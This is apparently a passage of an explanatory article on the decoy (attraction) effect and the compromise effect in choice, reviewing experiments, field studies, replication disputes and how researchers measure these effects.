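But Pettibone and Wedell (2007), in *Testing alternative explanations of phantom decoy effects*, describe such phantoms as increasing the target's share. An experiment with gambles, described in the section on information, found the reverse. Simonson and Tversky also tested phantoms that were better than the target. The target gained in some cases, lost in others, and was unaffected in the rest. They suspected that the results depended partly on why people thought the phantom was unavailable, since the reason could suggest that it was either popular or unpopular.

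Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, could explain why a superior phantom sometimes helps. In SciTechDaily's account of ordinary decoys, people use the decoy as a reference point and judge the other options as gains or losses from it. The table compares X and Y with an ordinary decoy and with the phantom, assuming that losses count double.

| Reference point | X = (8, 4) | Y = (4, 8) |
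|---|---|---|
| Decoy at (7, 3) | +1 and +1, total 2 | −3 and +5, total −1 |
| Phantom at (9, 5) | −1 and −1, total −4 | −5 and +3, total −7 |

X ranks higher in both rows because Y always involves a large loss of size. If losses counted the same as gains, X and Y would tie. However, the account implies that a superior phantom should reliably help the target if people use it as their reference point. It does not explain why Simonson and Tversky's results were mixed.

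### Why higher-quality brands gain more

Timothy Heath and Subimal Chatterjee combined the results of earlier decoy experiments in *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands* (1995). They found that decoys took more share from lower-quality competitors than from higher-quality ones. The results violated the constant-ratio rule for both lower-quality and higher-quality targets, but violated regularity only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Decoys typically did not raise the share of a lower-quality target, which gained only relative to its competitor.

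The share of Simonson's $1.90 beer rose from 31% to 43%, so a lower-quality brand can sometimes gain share of all choices too. Heath and Chatterjee also ran a large experiment in which the more traditional of two groups showed the same pattern as the earlier studies, but the other showed the reverse, so the advantage of higher-quality brands does not apply to everyone. Their analysis also found range effects that earlier work had not supported. The equal gains from moderate and extreme range decoys in 1982 are therefore evidence against the simplest range explanation, but they do not show that range has no influence.

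### Decoys in real markets

The most famous commercial example is a subscription offer from *The Economist*. It listed a web subscription for $59, a print subscription for $125, and print and web together for the same $125. The behavioural economist Dan Ariely tried the offers on 100 students. According to the Queensland University of Technology, with all three offers, 84% chose the combined subscription and 16% chose the web one. When the print subscription was removed, 68% chose the web one.

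In the usual version of the story, the shorter menu leaves out the print subscription, so adding it raised the combined offer's share from 32% to 84%. QUT describes the shorter menu as a choice between web and print. In that version, the added option would be the combined offer, which is better than print alone at the same price, so its popularity would need no special explanation.

Even in the usual version, the figures show what students said they would choose, and these accounts give no sales data from the magazine. The 52-point rise is far larger than the average in the 1982 experiment. Some of the rise could come from readers inferring from the print offer that the publisher considers print alone worth $125. The example predates Ariely's account. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) traces it to a 2004 publication by Ran Kivetz and others.

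Real shoppers often get less precise information than participants in experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) point out in *The Limits of Attraction* that someone buying a television looks at the pictures on the screens instead of comparing quality scores. Decoys may then be harder to recognise, and several attempts to reproduce the effect with such products have failed.

Kato and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. An artist might offer a basic plan for 300 yen, a plan with better rewards for 500, and a decoy for 1,000 with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. They emailed 7,584 artists who had two plans, encouraging them to add a decoy, and sent no such email to another 994. In the final sample, only 4.4% of the artists who got the email added one, compared with 0.9% of the others, so the estimated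 effect depends on very few artists and is imprecise.

Sales clearly rose only for artists in the middle half of the sales ranking, mainly because those artists gained subscribers. The attraction effect should instead move people from the 300-yen plan to the 500-yen one. The average price paid by new subscribers to these two original plans rose for the same artists, which fits such a move, but the result was barely significant. Fans may also choose the 1,000-yen plan because they want to give an artist more money, and for those fans it isn't really inferior.

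Diamond decoys can arise without anyone planning them. In an example from UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, a 1.05-carat stone might cost no more than a one-carat stone that is otherwise no better. In *Profiting from the Decoy Effect* (2020), Wu and Cosguner estimated from a large online jeweller's sales data that shoppers noticed dominance only 11% to 25% of the time, but that when they did, the dominating diamond sold at 1.8 to 3.2 times its usual rate. If shoppers noticed 20% of the time and the rate then doubled, the average rate would rise by 20%. Wu and Cosguner estimated that the effect raised the retailer's gross profit by 14.3% in total.

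Wu and Cosguner used sales data to infer how often shoppers noticed that one diamond dominated another. But a dominating diamond may also be a bargain, which would sell quickly even if the inferior diamond were not on the site. The estimates therefore depend on how well the model accounts for price and quality.

The largest of these studies found a much smaller effect. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. It used shop prices and quality ratings from the wine app Vivino to find 20 pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other was rated higher. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and rated higher than the average of the other wines available, customers' preference shifted towards it by about one percentage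 point. The size of the shift depended on customers' past purchases.

Devine and colleagues did not know exactly what was on the shelves, so they took the menu to be the wines that customers bought in the same shop on the same day. They also compared each wine with an average, and a wine can beat the average of several others without dominating any of them. Both choices could make a real effect harder to detect. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* cites the study when it describes decoys as a nudge, a way to influence choices without forbidding any. But Devine and colleagues did not add or remove any wines, so their results do not show how much a shop could change its sales by adding a decoy.

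## When the decoy effect disappears or reverses

In the wine study, real shoppers' choices shifted only slightly, and some researchers doubt that decoys matter much outside the laboratory. The dispute intensified in 2014, when the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two sets of largely unsuccessful attempts to produce the attraction effect, along with replies from Simonson and from Huber, Payne and Puto.

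In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin suggest that the decoy effect may depend on describing every option with numbers. They ran 19 studies with options that people could taste, see or recognise by name, and randomly gave each person either two options or the same two plus a decoy. The table shows four of the studies.

| Target | Competitor | Decoy | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy | Decoy's share |
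|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape drink | Cherry drink | Grape drink at half strength | 53% | 39% | 6% |
| Large flat | Small flat with an ocean view | Almost as large a flat, with a dirty window | 43% | 48% | 2% |
| Very nice hotel room at $180 | Average room at $120 | Less nice room at $180 | 70% | 67% | 13% |
| Volvic spring water | Penta water | "Duck Fart" spring water | 70% | 52% | 2% |

None of the 19 studies found a significant attraction effect. The target's share rose in three, stayed the same in two and fell in 14. On average, the target lost about six percentage points and the decoy took about 6% of the choices, so the competitor's share hardly changed. This is roughly what would happen if the few people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the target, which it resembled.

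With bottled water, by contrast, Volvic's share fell by 18 percentage points. Only 2% of people chose the decoy, so most of that share went to the competitor. This is a repulsion effect, in which a decoy lowers the share of the option it resembles, and it was the only statistically significant one in the 19 studies.

Frederick and his co-authors knew of only five earlier studies that had found an attraction effect with realistic options, two of them by Simonson and Tversky. They could not replicate any of the five. They also could not reproduce the result for *The Economist*'s subscriptions, for which Kivetz and others had reported a rise from 43% to 72%.

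In *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, Yang and Lynn (2014) tried 91 times to produce the effect, using 23 kinds of product. They found 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected given their studies' statistical power. If decoys had no effect, about five of the 91 tests would still pass the usual 5% threshold. When pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options, attraction effects appeared no more often than expected by chance.

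### The same choice in numbers and in pictures

The drinks and hotel rooms differ from the products in earlier experiments in many ways besides format, so Frederick and his co-authors ran further experiments in which they changed only how they presented one attribute. Some people saw the chance of winning a gamble as a percentage, and others saw it as the shaded part of a wheel. In the television study, people saw either a rating for picture quality or a photograph whose sharpness showed that quality.

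| Target and competitor | Format | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516, or 73% chance of $197 | Numbers | 14% | 28% |
| | Wheels | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33, or 73% chance of $12 | Numbers | 21% | 37% |
| | Wheels | 34% | 35% |
| Television at $350, or a better one at $503 | Ratings | 33% | 57% |
| | Photographs | 53% | 35% |

The decoy made people more likely to choose the target every time the gambles were shown only as numbers. When they were shown as wheels, the decoy had almost no effect, even though hardly anyone chose it, which suggests that people could see it was a bad gamble. But the wheels also changed how people chose between the two main gambles. The risky gamble was about as popular on wheels without a decoy as it was in numbers with one, so the two formats had different baselines for measuring the decoy's effect.

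The drop from 53% to 35% for the photographed television narrowly missed statistical significance. In a repeat with 4,033 web users, the decoy again helped the target when quality was given as a rating, but it had no effect when quality was shown in photographs, so the repulsion effect disappeared. Between 13% and 16% of these users chose the decoy, probably because many clicked at random to get back to the page they wanted. The researchers had to correct for this before interpreting the results.

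Asking people to estimate or rate the options numerically did not reliably restore the effect. In one experiment, 511 picnickers saw the wheels, and half of them wrote down the chance of winning before they chose. Their estimates were accurate, averaging 71% for the 73% gamble, but the decoy still did not raise the target's share. When people rated the televisions' pictures before choosing, the target's share rose from 34% to 41%, a smaller gain than with printed ratings.

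Across 38 studies, Frederick and his co-authors found a significant attraction effect in four of five comparisons with numbers alone, in two of five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers, and in none of the 27 studies where people had to judge at least one attribute themselves. They point out that the usual explanations depend on numbers. A shopper can work out that they would pay $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon with one car and $7,000 with another, but there is no such rate for grape flavour against cherry. It is also hard to see how a weak grape drink could make the difference between grape and cherry seem smaller.

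### What the two sides disagreed about

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that five conditions inhibit the effect. People may already strongly prefer one of the main options. They may not notice that the target beats the decoy, or they may differ in how much they value each attribute. They may also strongly dislike the decoy, or like it enough to choose it. Huber and his colleagues argued that studies would get inconsistent results if any of these conditions held.

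Simonson (2014), in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, was not surprised by the failures either. He thought people's values and the products' attributes usually matter more than a decoy, so a decoy often has no visible effect. He still maintained that the effect is common in well-designed studies and in real life, especially when price is one of the attributes. He criticised Frederick and his co-authors for not following earlier experiments closely enough, and thought most of Yang and Lynn's studies had not properly tested the effect.

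The two sides mostly agreed about what happens in experiments. Neither denied that decoys work with tables of numbers or expected them to work with most pictures. They disagreed mainly about how important the effect was. Frederick and his co-authors were interested in shops, and thought the effect required such restrictive conditions that it had little practical use. Huber and his colleagues had set out to test regularity, and one dependable violation, even under unusual conditions, is enough to show that people do not always choose by fixed rankings. They wrote that the effect "may be one of the biggest exports from marketing research to other fields" (quoted in Crosetto and Gaudeul, 2016).

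According to *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Trendl and colleagues tested in 2021 whether the effect would return with realistic options, in this case films, once they took account of all five obstacles that Huber and his colleagues had named. They found an effect of precisely zero. The obstacles therefore cannot explain every failure, although later experiments with other pictures found large effects.

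### Layout, experience and time

Even when options are described with numbers, the effect depends on how the numbers are laid out. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, review experiments by Cataldo and Cohen that presented the same information in two kinds of table. If a table compares three bicycles by weight and price, for example, giving each bicycle its own row puts the prices in one column, where they are easy to compare. When each option had its own row, people showed attraction and compromise effects, and the similarity effect reversed. When each option had its own column, people showed a similarity effect, little or no attraction effect and a reversed compromise effect.

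Context effects also depend on whether people read about an option or learn about it by trying it. Someone can read that a gamble pays $4 with a probability of 80%, or can play it repeatedly and see how often it pays. Spektor and colleagues report that when people learn from experience, the attraction effect shrinks, vanishes or reverses, the compromise effect reverses, and the similarity effect stays the same.

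Deadlines weaken the attraction effect, as in the time-pressure experiment described earlier. When people had 1.5 seconds to choose between lotteries shown as coloured, tilted rectangles, they showed no attraction effect. The similarity effect, however, can appear within a quarter of a second. Across eight experiments in which people chose at their own pace, their fastest decisions tended to show a repulsion effect and their slower ones an attraction effect. An experiment's overall result may therefore combine the two effects.

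Spektor and colleagues suggest that all these findings depend on how precisely people perceive the options. In the earlier example, the target flat is at (8, 4), the competitor at (4, 8) and the decoy at (7, 3). Someone who misjudges each score by a point or two may not notice that the target beats the decoy on both attributes, which is what produces an attraction effect. But they can still see that the decoy is more like the target than like the competitor, and this resemblance produces a similarity effect.

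Spektor and colleagues simulated how often blurred scores preserve each relation, but did not build a full model of choice. Their idea explains the effects of haste and experience better than it explains Frederick's results with the wheels. People judged the wheels accurately and avoided the decoy, but its presence still did not make them more likely to choose the target.

### Judging rectangles

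Several of the usual explanations for context effects don't apply when people judge which shape is largest. The question has a correct answer, so they don't have to work out their tastes or justify their choice to others. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues (2013) showed 53 students three black rectangles at a time and asked which had the largest area. Height and width took the place of price and quality. Two of the rectangles had the same area, one tall and one wide, and the third, the decoy, was slightly smaller than the one it resembled.

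Each student made 720 choices, including 180 easy ones that tested whether they were paying attention. With range decoys, which were smaller on the target's weaker dimension, students chose one rectangle 56% of the time when it was the target and 45% when it was the competitor. They chose the other 51% of the time as the target and 41% as the competitor. Decoys that were smaller on both dimensions had a weaker effect, and frequency decoys, which were smaller only on the target's stronger dimension, had no significant effect. The 1982 experiment with consumer products had found the same order of effect sizes.

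Trueblood and colleagues concluded that context effects come from the basic process of making decisions, and therefore doubted explanations limited to consumer choice. But the rectangles in their experiment were arranged roughly in a row. In 2018, Spektor and colleagues placed three rectangles at the corners of a triangle and reported a repulsion effect, the reverse of the decoy effect.

In *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, Rath and colleagues looked for the reason and argued that the decoy effect requires a decoy that loses clearly to the target but not to the competitor when people compare whole options. If people compare the options two at a time and choose the one that wins most often, a decoy that loses easily to both gives each a win and makes no difference. The decoy helps the target only if it loses to the target more reliably than to the competitor. With rectangles,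 this difference may be small, because a decoy with a smaller area loses to both.

To get a larger difference, Rath and colleagues made star-like shapes by cutting a triangle out of each side of a rectangle. Participants imagined the shapes drawn in sand and chose the one that would need the least extra sand to become a square. When shown two shapes at a time, people picked the target over the decoy more reliably than they picked the competitor over the decoy. This gap in accuracy was 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles.

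They then showed three shapes at the corners of a triangle. With stars, the target received 53.7% of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, a significant attraction effect. With rectangles, it received 50.0%. They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Spektor and others, which had reported a repulsion effect with bars, and found no reliable effect in either direction.

The result for stars fits the explanation, but the tasks for stars and rectangles also differed, so the size of the gap may not be the only cause. The 53.7% excludes choices of the decoy, so people chose the target more than half the time overall only if they chose the decoy less than about 7% of the time.

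The explanation also has to account for why rectangles arranged in a row produce an attraction effect. Rath and colleagues asked another 42 people to compare pairs of rectangles and rate the difficulty. They rated comparisons between the target and the decoy as easier than those between the competitor and the decoy, and horizontal pairs as easier than diagonal ones. The size of the target's advantage also depended on the alignment. A row may therefore draw more attention to the comparison that helps the target, although difficulty ratings for pairs do not show where people look when they see three shapes.

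### Pictures of amounts and pictures of kinds

The experiments with television photographs and grape drinks suggested that decoys fail whenever people must rely on their senses. In *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023) instead expected decoys to work when options differ in a visible amount, such as size or distance, and to work less well or backfire when they differ in a visible quality, such as colour or shape. People can see that one bottle holds twice as much as another, but they can't compare red and green in that way.

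In one test of amounts, about 1,500 people chose between two full bottles of olive oil, one big and expensive, the other small and cheap. The decoy matched one of them in size and price but contained less oil. Other tests of amounts used seats at different distances from two speakers, pool tables on which a ball had to stop in a white area, and photographs of different sizes and resolutions. Tests of kinds used scarf fabrics, logos and arrow signs. The shares below exclude people who chose the decoy.

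| Target | Comparison menu | Target's share on comparison menu | Target's share with its decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big bottle | No decoy | 43% | 70% |
| Small bottle | No decoy | 57% | 80% |
| Right-hand seat | Decoy for the other seat | 40% | 58% |
| Big pool table | Decoy for the other table | 32% | 42% |
| Big photograph | Decoy for the other photograph | 28% | 57% |
| Scarf fabric | No decoy | 65% | 55% |
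| Logo | No decoy | 55% | 46% |
| Arrow sign | No decoy | 40% | 32% |

The gains for the bottles are larger than the average gain in the 1982 experiment, even though participants saw no numbers. The effect persisted when the researchers added price tags, put the decoy at the side, or stacked the bottles with the competitor between the target and the decoy. Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) describes three online experiments that showed options as points on a scatterplot. Two gave good evidence for an attraction effect, and one was inconclusive.

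The three repulsion effects are smaller but hard to dismiss, at least for the logos and signs. The logo decoy had uneven spacing between its letters, and only 1.5% of people who saw it chose it. Only 0.2% of people who saw the arrow sign decoy chose it. The competitor's share rose from 45% to about 53% with the logo decoy and from 60% to 68% with the sign decoy. Regularity rules out any such gain, so repulsion effects can violate it, as attraction effects can. The scarves are weaker evidence because the researchers had to exclude nearly half the participants, who did not see the decoy as worse than the target.

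The logos and signs may also differ from the bottles in how clearly the competitor beats the decoy. The two main logos were both evenly spaced but had different typefaces, so someone who liked the competitor's typeface would rank the badly spaced logo below both. Many of the decoys in Frederick's studies would also rank last, since most people would rather have a fresh apple than a mouldy orange. By Rath and colleagues' reasoning, such decoys should have no effect. That would explain many of the failures, but not why the logo and sign decoys made people less likely to choose the target.

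### Why a decoy can hurt its target

One possible cause is that a bad option makes others of its kind less appealing. *The Limits of Attraction* cites a thought experiment by the economist David Kreps, in which thinking about mediocre French food makes excellent French food less appealing. Brendl and colleagues suggest that someone who sees two blue shirts and a white one may treat the blue shirts as examples of one type, and judge each partly by what that type is like. A badly made blue shirt then makes a good one seem worse. With bottles, people can compare the amounts directly, and the contrast makes the fuller bottle look better.

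Tainting would explain the bottled water result, since an absurd brand of spring water could make another spring water less attractive. But Brendl and colleagues describe their account as speculation, and they did not measure whether people liked the target less after seeing the decoy.

A decoy can also take choices from the target because some people think the decoy is just as good. This is a similarity effect, although it looks like repulsion if an experimenter counts only the target's losses. It could explain part of the scarf result if some participants who liked the decoy remained after the exclusions. It cannot explain the arrow-sign result, because the competitor gained even though almost nobody chose the decoy.

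*Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* proposes a cause that can apply when attributes are given as numbers. If the target and the decoy both have extreme values on the attribute that favours the target, people may class both as high and stop comparing the values. They then turn to the other attribute, where the competitor is better. For example, someone choosing between flats might regard two of them as "huge" and then look only at location.

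Attention could have a similar effect without extreme values. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* describes a 2022 model by Trueblood and others in which a decoy helps or hurts the target depending on which pairs of options people compare most. The decoy hurts the target, an effect called repulsion, when people pay too much attention to dissimilar pairs. This model could account for the different layouts of the rectangles, but predicting a reversal in advance requires evidence of which pairs people will compare.

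The target's popularity before the decoy appears also influences the effect. Brendl and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Evangelidis and others that found attraction effects more often when the target was the less popular of the two main options. So for the arrow signs they chose a target that only 40% of people preferred. The decoy still made people less likely to choose it, so repulsion does not require a popular target.

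### Relative and absolute share

Some of the apparent reversals depend on how researchers measure the effect. Many recent experiments use two menus of three options and never show people the two main options alone. Each menu has a decoy for a different main option, so each main option is the target once and the competitor once. Researchers then usually calculate the target's relative share, meaning its share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor. If the constant-ratio rule holds, this share averages 50% over the two menus.

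Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, found a mistake in a common way of calculating that average. Many researchers add up the choices from both menus before dividing. This gives more weight to the menu on which fewer people chose the third option. In an example by Katsimpokis and his co-authors, there is no effect on average, but adding the choices together produces one:

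| | Target | Competitor | Target's relative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First menu | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Second menu | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Choices added together | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| Average of the two shares | – | – | 50% |

The correction calculates the share for each menu separately and then averages the two. Katsimpokis and colleagues applied both methods to five published data sets with 738 participants, testing each for attraction, similarity and compromise effects. The conclusion changed in four of the 15 tests. Two similarity effects and one compromise effect disappeared, and one compromise effect appeared. The attraction results stayed the same because few people choose a dominated decoy, so the two menus have similar totals.

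Even with this correction, a relative share above 50% does not show that regularity is violated. Suppose that on both menus the target gets 48% of all choices, the competitor 42% and the decoy 10%. The target's relative share is 53%, so the constant-ratio rule fails. But its absolute share, meaning its share of all choices, is 48%, which is compatible with regularity. Only an average absolute share above 50% shows a violation, for the reason given earlier for the two cars.

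Castillo points out that researchers have used the name "attraction effect" for two different effects. One violates regularity, and the other violates a more demanding rule called the weak axiom of stochastic revealed preference. A study can therefore find an attraction effect in one sense but not the other.

Katsimpokis and colleagues tested absolute share in four of the data sets, all of which had originally shown an attraction effect. Three still did, including two with consumer products. The exception was a 2015 experiment with rectangles, where the target's average absolute share was probably between 48% and 53%. They also reanalysed the 2018 experiments with rectangles arranged in a triangle. In the first, the original researchers had reported a repulsion effect both when people were trying to win money and when they were trying not to lose it, but by absolute share there was none in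 either case.

An absolute share of 50% or less does not prove that regularity holds. Suppose X gets 70% of choices when it is the target and Y gets 29% when it is the target, for an average of 49.5%. If 70% of people choose X from the pair, these figures do not violate regularity. If only 60% do, X's rise to 70% is a violation, but the average is still 49.5%. Researchers who use the two-menu design can miss such violations because it leaves out the pair.

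*Where are the context effects?* (Cai and Pleskac, 2023) combined 29,538 observations from 23 papers. All three context effects robustly affected relative share, but the attraction and compromise effects only weakly affected absolute share. Evidence against the constant-ratio rule is therefore much stronger than evidence against regularity, even for the attraction effect, which first seemed to refute regularity. Cai and Pleskac also found that nearly all the studies had used the same arrangement of attribute values, and that leading models make different predictions for other arrangements.

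### Averages over people who differ

In a 2000 paper that Katsimpokis and colleagues cite, Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch showed that a group can display a context effect that none of its members has. This happens when the members have different but stable tastes, as in the earlier example of pooled shares. Such differences cannot explain a rise in an option's absolute share.

Averaging can also hide real effects. If a decoy raises the target's share by ten points among 55 of every 100 people and lowers it by ten points among the other 45, the average gain is one point, and an experimenter would probably report that decoys have no effect. In 2016, Liew, Howe and Little grouped participants by how they chose and found several distinct patterns that the averages had hidden.

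The proportion of people who show an effect is weak evidence by itself that people differ consistently. In Trueblood and colleagues' experiment, 69% of students favoured the target with range decoys and 59% with frequency decoys, but random variation alone would lead about half of them to favour it. Comparing each person's results across different effects gives better evidence. In all five data sets that Katsimpokis and colleagues examined, people who showed a stronger attraction effect also tended to show a stronger compromise effect (correlations of 0.23 to 0.55) and a weaker similarity effect (−0.26 to −0.55). Random variation would not produce the same pattern in every data set, so people seem to differ consistently in how they respond to a third option, even where the average effect is close to zero.

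## The middle option and the compromise effect

A third option can also help an existing one without being worse than it. If Z = (12, 0) is added to the flats X = (8, 4) and Y = (4, 8), X becomes the middle option, because Z is larger than X and has an even worse location. Each flat beats every other on one attribute and loses to it on the other, so none dominates another, and the chooser still has to decide how much location to give up for more space. In the compromise effect, X still gains when Z is added, at least relative to Y.

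The standard theory predicts the opposite. Suppose that satisfaction grows with the square root of each score, so that the first few points matter most, and that people's weights on size and location are spread evenly, as before. Without Z, X and Y get 50% each. Once Z is available, everyone who puts more than about 76% of the weight on size switches from X to Z. The shares become 26% for X, 50% for Y and 24% for Z.

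Simonson and Tversky call the general form of this prediction the betweenness inequality. If X lies between Y and Z on every attribute, adding Z should lower X's share relative to Y's. This follows from fixed rankings if people who like Z best are more likely than others to prefer X to Y, which is plausible for people who want a huge flat. The compromise effect contradicts the inequality, so it is evidence against fixed rankings even when regularity holds because no existing option's share of all choices rises. It is weaker evidence than a breach of regularity, because fixed but unusual rankings could produce the same shares. For example, if most people who liked the huge flat best liked the small one second and the middle one least, adding the huge flat would mostly take customers from the small one.

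### Televisions, calculators and cameras

Simonson predicted the effect in 1989 and tested it on the same 372 students who took the decoy tests with beers and cars. In one test, the options were a $350 television, a $299 one with a slightly worse picture, and a third set whose price varied. When the third set cost $503, 51% of students chose the $350 set and 23% the $299 one. When it cost $146, 43% chose the $350 set and 48% the $299 one. The group therefore reversed its ranking of the two sets, preferring whichever was in the middle of the price range.

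With calculators, he moved the whole menu along a line on which each extra function came with a higher risk of repair:

| Functions | Chance of repair within two years | First menu | Second menu | Third menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5% | – | – |
| 16 | 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 | 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 | 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 | 9% | – | – | 24% |

People chose the calculator with 16 functions as often as the one with 24 when it was the middle option, but much less often when it was at the end. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and nine of the 11 differences were statistically significant. One mouthwash was an exception. It received 47% of choices as the middle option, but 52% on one of the menus where it was at the end.

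These results break the constant-ratio rule, but they do not show that choices violated regularity. Regularity applies only when one menu contains another, and the calculator menus all have three options. The television results pass the indirect test that the car results in the 1982 experiment failed, because the two televisions' shares as the middle option add up to 99%, just under the limit of 100%.

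Simonson's most informative test used calculator batteries, with an extreme option that students could see but not choose. When students saw only two batteries, 57% chose one that lasted 12 hours and 43% chose one that lasted 14 hours but was more likely to corrode. The 14-hour battery's share rose to 60% when students also saw an unavailable 16-hour battery with an even higher risk of corrosion. When the unavailable battery instead lasted 10 hours and had no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. If people had fixed rankings, the proportions would have been the same in all three cases. These shifts are therefore more direct evidence against random utility than the calculator results are, unless students took a battery's unavailability as a sign that it was popular.

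In the best-known demonstration, Simonson and Tversky used Minolta cameras, with pictures, descriptions and prices from a shopping catalogue.

| Camera | Price | Share of 106 people offered two | Share of 115 people offered three |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-370 | $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i | $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i | $469.99 | – | 21% |

Adding the top camera reduced the cheapest camera's share by 28 percentage points, although one would expect it to take most of its customers from the 3000i, the next best. The 3000i's share of the choices between the two original cameras rose from 50% to 72%, which clearly violates both the constant-ratio rule and the betweenness inequality. Its share of all choices rose only from 50% to 57%. This increase is about one standard error for groups of this size, so the experiment is not good evidence against regularity.

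### Extremeness aversion and polarisation

Simonson and Tversky explain the effect by extremeness aversion, a tendency to find an option less attractive when it is at one end of the range on offer. They derive this tendency from loss aversion. In their account, people compare each option with the others on the menu and give its disadvantages more weight than equal advantages.

Suppose disadvantages count double. Compared with Y, X is four points better on size and four worse on location, so it scores 4 − 8 = −4. Compared with Z, X is four points worse on size and four better on location, so it scores −4 again. Y and Z differ by eight points on each attribute, so each scores −8 against the other. The table adds up each option's scores from these pairwise comparisons, as does the model in *Context-Dependent Preferences*. The last column shows the results if disadvantages count double only for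 location.

| Menu | Flat | Double on both attributes | Double on location only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | −4 | −4 |
| | Y | −4 | 0 |
| X and Z | X | −4 | 0 |
| | Z | −4 | −4 |
| X, Y and Z | X | −8 | −4 |
| | Y | −12 | 0 |
| | Z | −12 | −12 |

When disadvantages on both attributes count double, X ties with each rival in a pair but leads both by four points when all three are offered, because the middle option has only small disadvantages and each extreme has a large one. When only location disadvantages count double, adding Z leaves Y's lead over X at four points, but adding Y raises X's lead over Z from four to eight. People then avoid only one extreme, Z, the flat with the worst location.

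Simonson and Tversky call this one-sided form polarisation, and they found it repeatedly when options differed in price and quality. In one study, different groups chose among cassette players:

| Menu | Emerson, $39.99 | Sony, $64.99 | Sony, $149.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cheaper players | 45% | 55% | – |
| Two dearer players | – | 40% | 60% |
| Cheapest and dearest | 51% | – | 49% |
| All three | 9% | 48% | 43% |

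The Emerson was competitive against either Sony alone, but almost no one chose it when both were available. The most expensive player's share fell much less. Apparently people disliked getting the lowest quality more than paying the highest price. Simonson and Tversky speculate that quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only the means. In two further studies, polarisation favoured the attribute participants considered more important, which was sound quality for CD players and the probability of winning for bets.

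Simonson and Tversky report that in five of seven tests of polarisation, adding a middle option raised the share of the high-quality option, which violates regularity. A dental plan that covered 90% of costs got 43% of choices against a basic plan, and 47%, 45% or 55% when a middle plan was added at $165, $180 or $195. A powerful pair of binoculars got 55% against a weak pair, and 35%, 55% or 71% when a middle pair was added at $28, $32 or $36. The big gains came only when the middle option was poor value, so trade-off contrast may explain them better than extremeness aversion. With about 40 to 60 people in each group, even these gains could be due to chance.

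### Why people take the middle option

Simonson proposed instead that people who can't decide which attribute matters more choose the middle option because they can defend it as combining both. If so, the compromise effect should be stronger among people who expect others to judge their choices. A pilot study with 147 students supported this, but in the main experiment the effect was only 2.6 percentage points larger among students warned that the class would evaluate them, which was not statistically significant. The same warning had clearly strengthened the attraction effect. Simonson suspected that the warning had been too weak at two of the three universities, and the difference in the compromise effect was significant at the third.

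The predictions the 100 students made about a class's reactions suggest why the results were mixed. The students expected a middle option to draw less criticism but not to be easier to justify, perhaps because it isn't the best on any attribute. When asked whom they would be more likely to criticise, 65 chose someone who tended to avoid middle options and 35 chose someone who tended to pick them. Some described habitual compromisers as "wishy washy". A middle option may therefore appeal more to people who want to avoid criticism than to those who want a choice they can easily justify.

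Later experiments support that distinction. In 2000, Simonson and Nowlis found that asking people to state their reasons weakened the effect, possibly because people like to give unconventional ones (cited in Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher, *The Compromise Effect in Action*, 2016). Reasons can also favour an option that is not in the middle. In *Context Effects without Context* (2005), Alexander Chernev proposes that consumers see balance between an option's attributes as a reason to choose it. He finds that balance changes how the need to justify a choice affects extremeness aversion. For instance, a flat rated 6 for both size and location may look like a compromise even when it is not the middle option.

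Reasons and reputations cannot fully explain the compromise effect, because Trueblood and colleagues also found it when people judged the areas of rectangles. Loss aversion does not easily explain this result either, since a person loses nothing when one rectangle is shorter but wider than another.

A third possibility is that people do not know how much of one attribute they would give up for another, so they treat the middle option as the safest guess. They might infer from the product range what suits an average buyer, as the hiker with the rucksacks did. Simonson limited such inferences by printing the range of each attribute across the whole market, such as six to 98 functions for calculators. Simonson and Tversky repeated the camera experiment after showing everyone the same five cameras, including all three from the test, and found the effect again. So the effect can occur even when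 the third option tells people nothing new about the market. People may still be unsure what they want and use the available options to decide.

Several results that Pinger and colleagues review fit this uncertainty:

- Sheng and others (2005) found that people who knew a kind of product better were less likely to choose the middle option.
- Dhar and Simonson (2003) found that the effect weakened or disappeared when people could choose nothing. They suggested that people who are unsure of their preferences tend to choose the middle option when they have to choose, but would otherwise often choose nothing.
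- Chuang and others (2012) found a weaker effect when someone had recommended one of the extremes.
- Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman (2000) found a weaker effect under time pressure.

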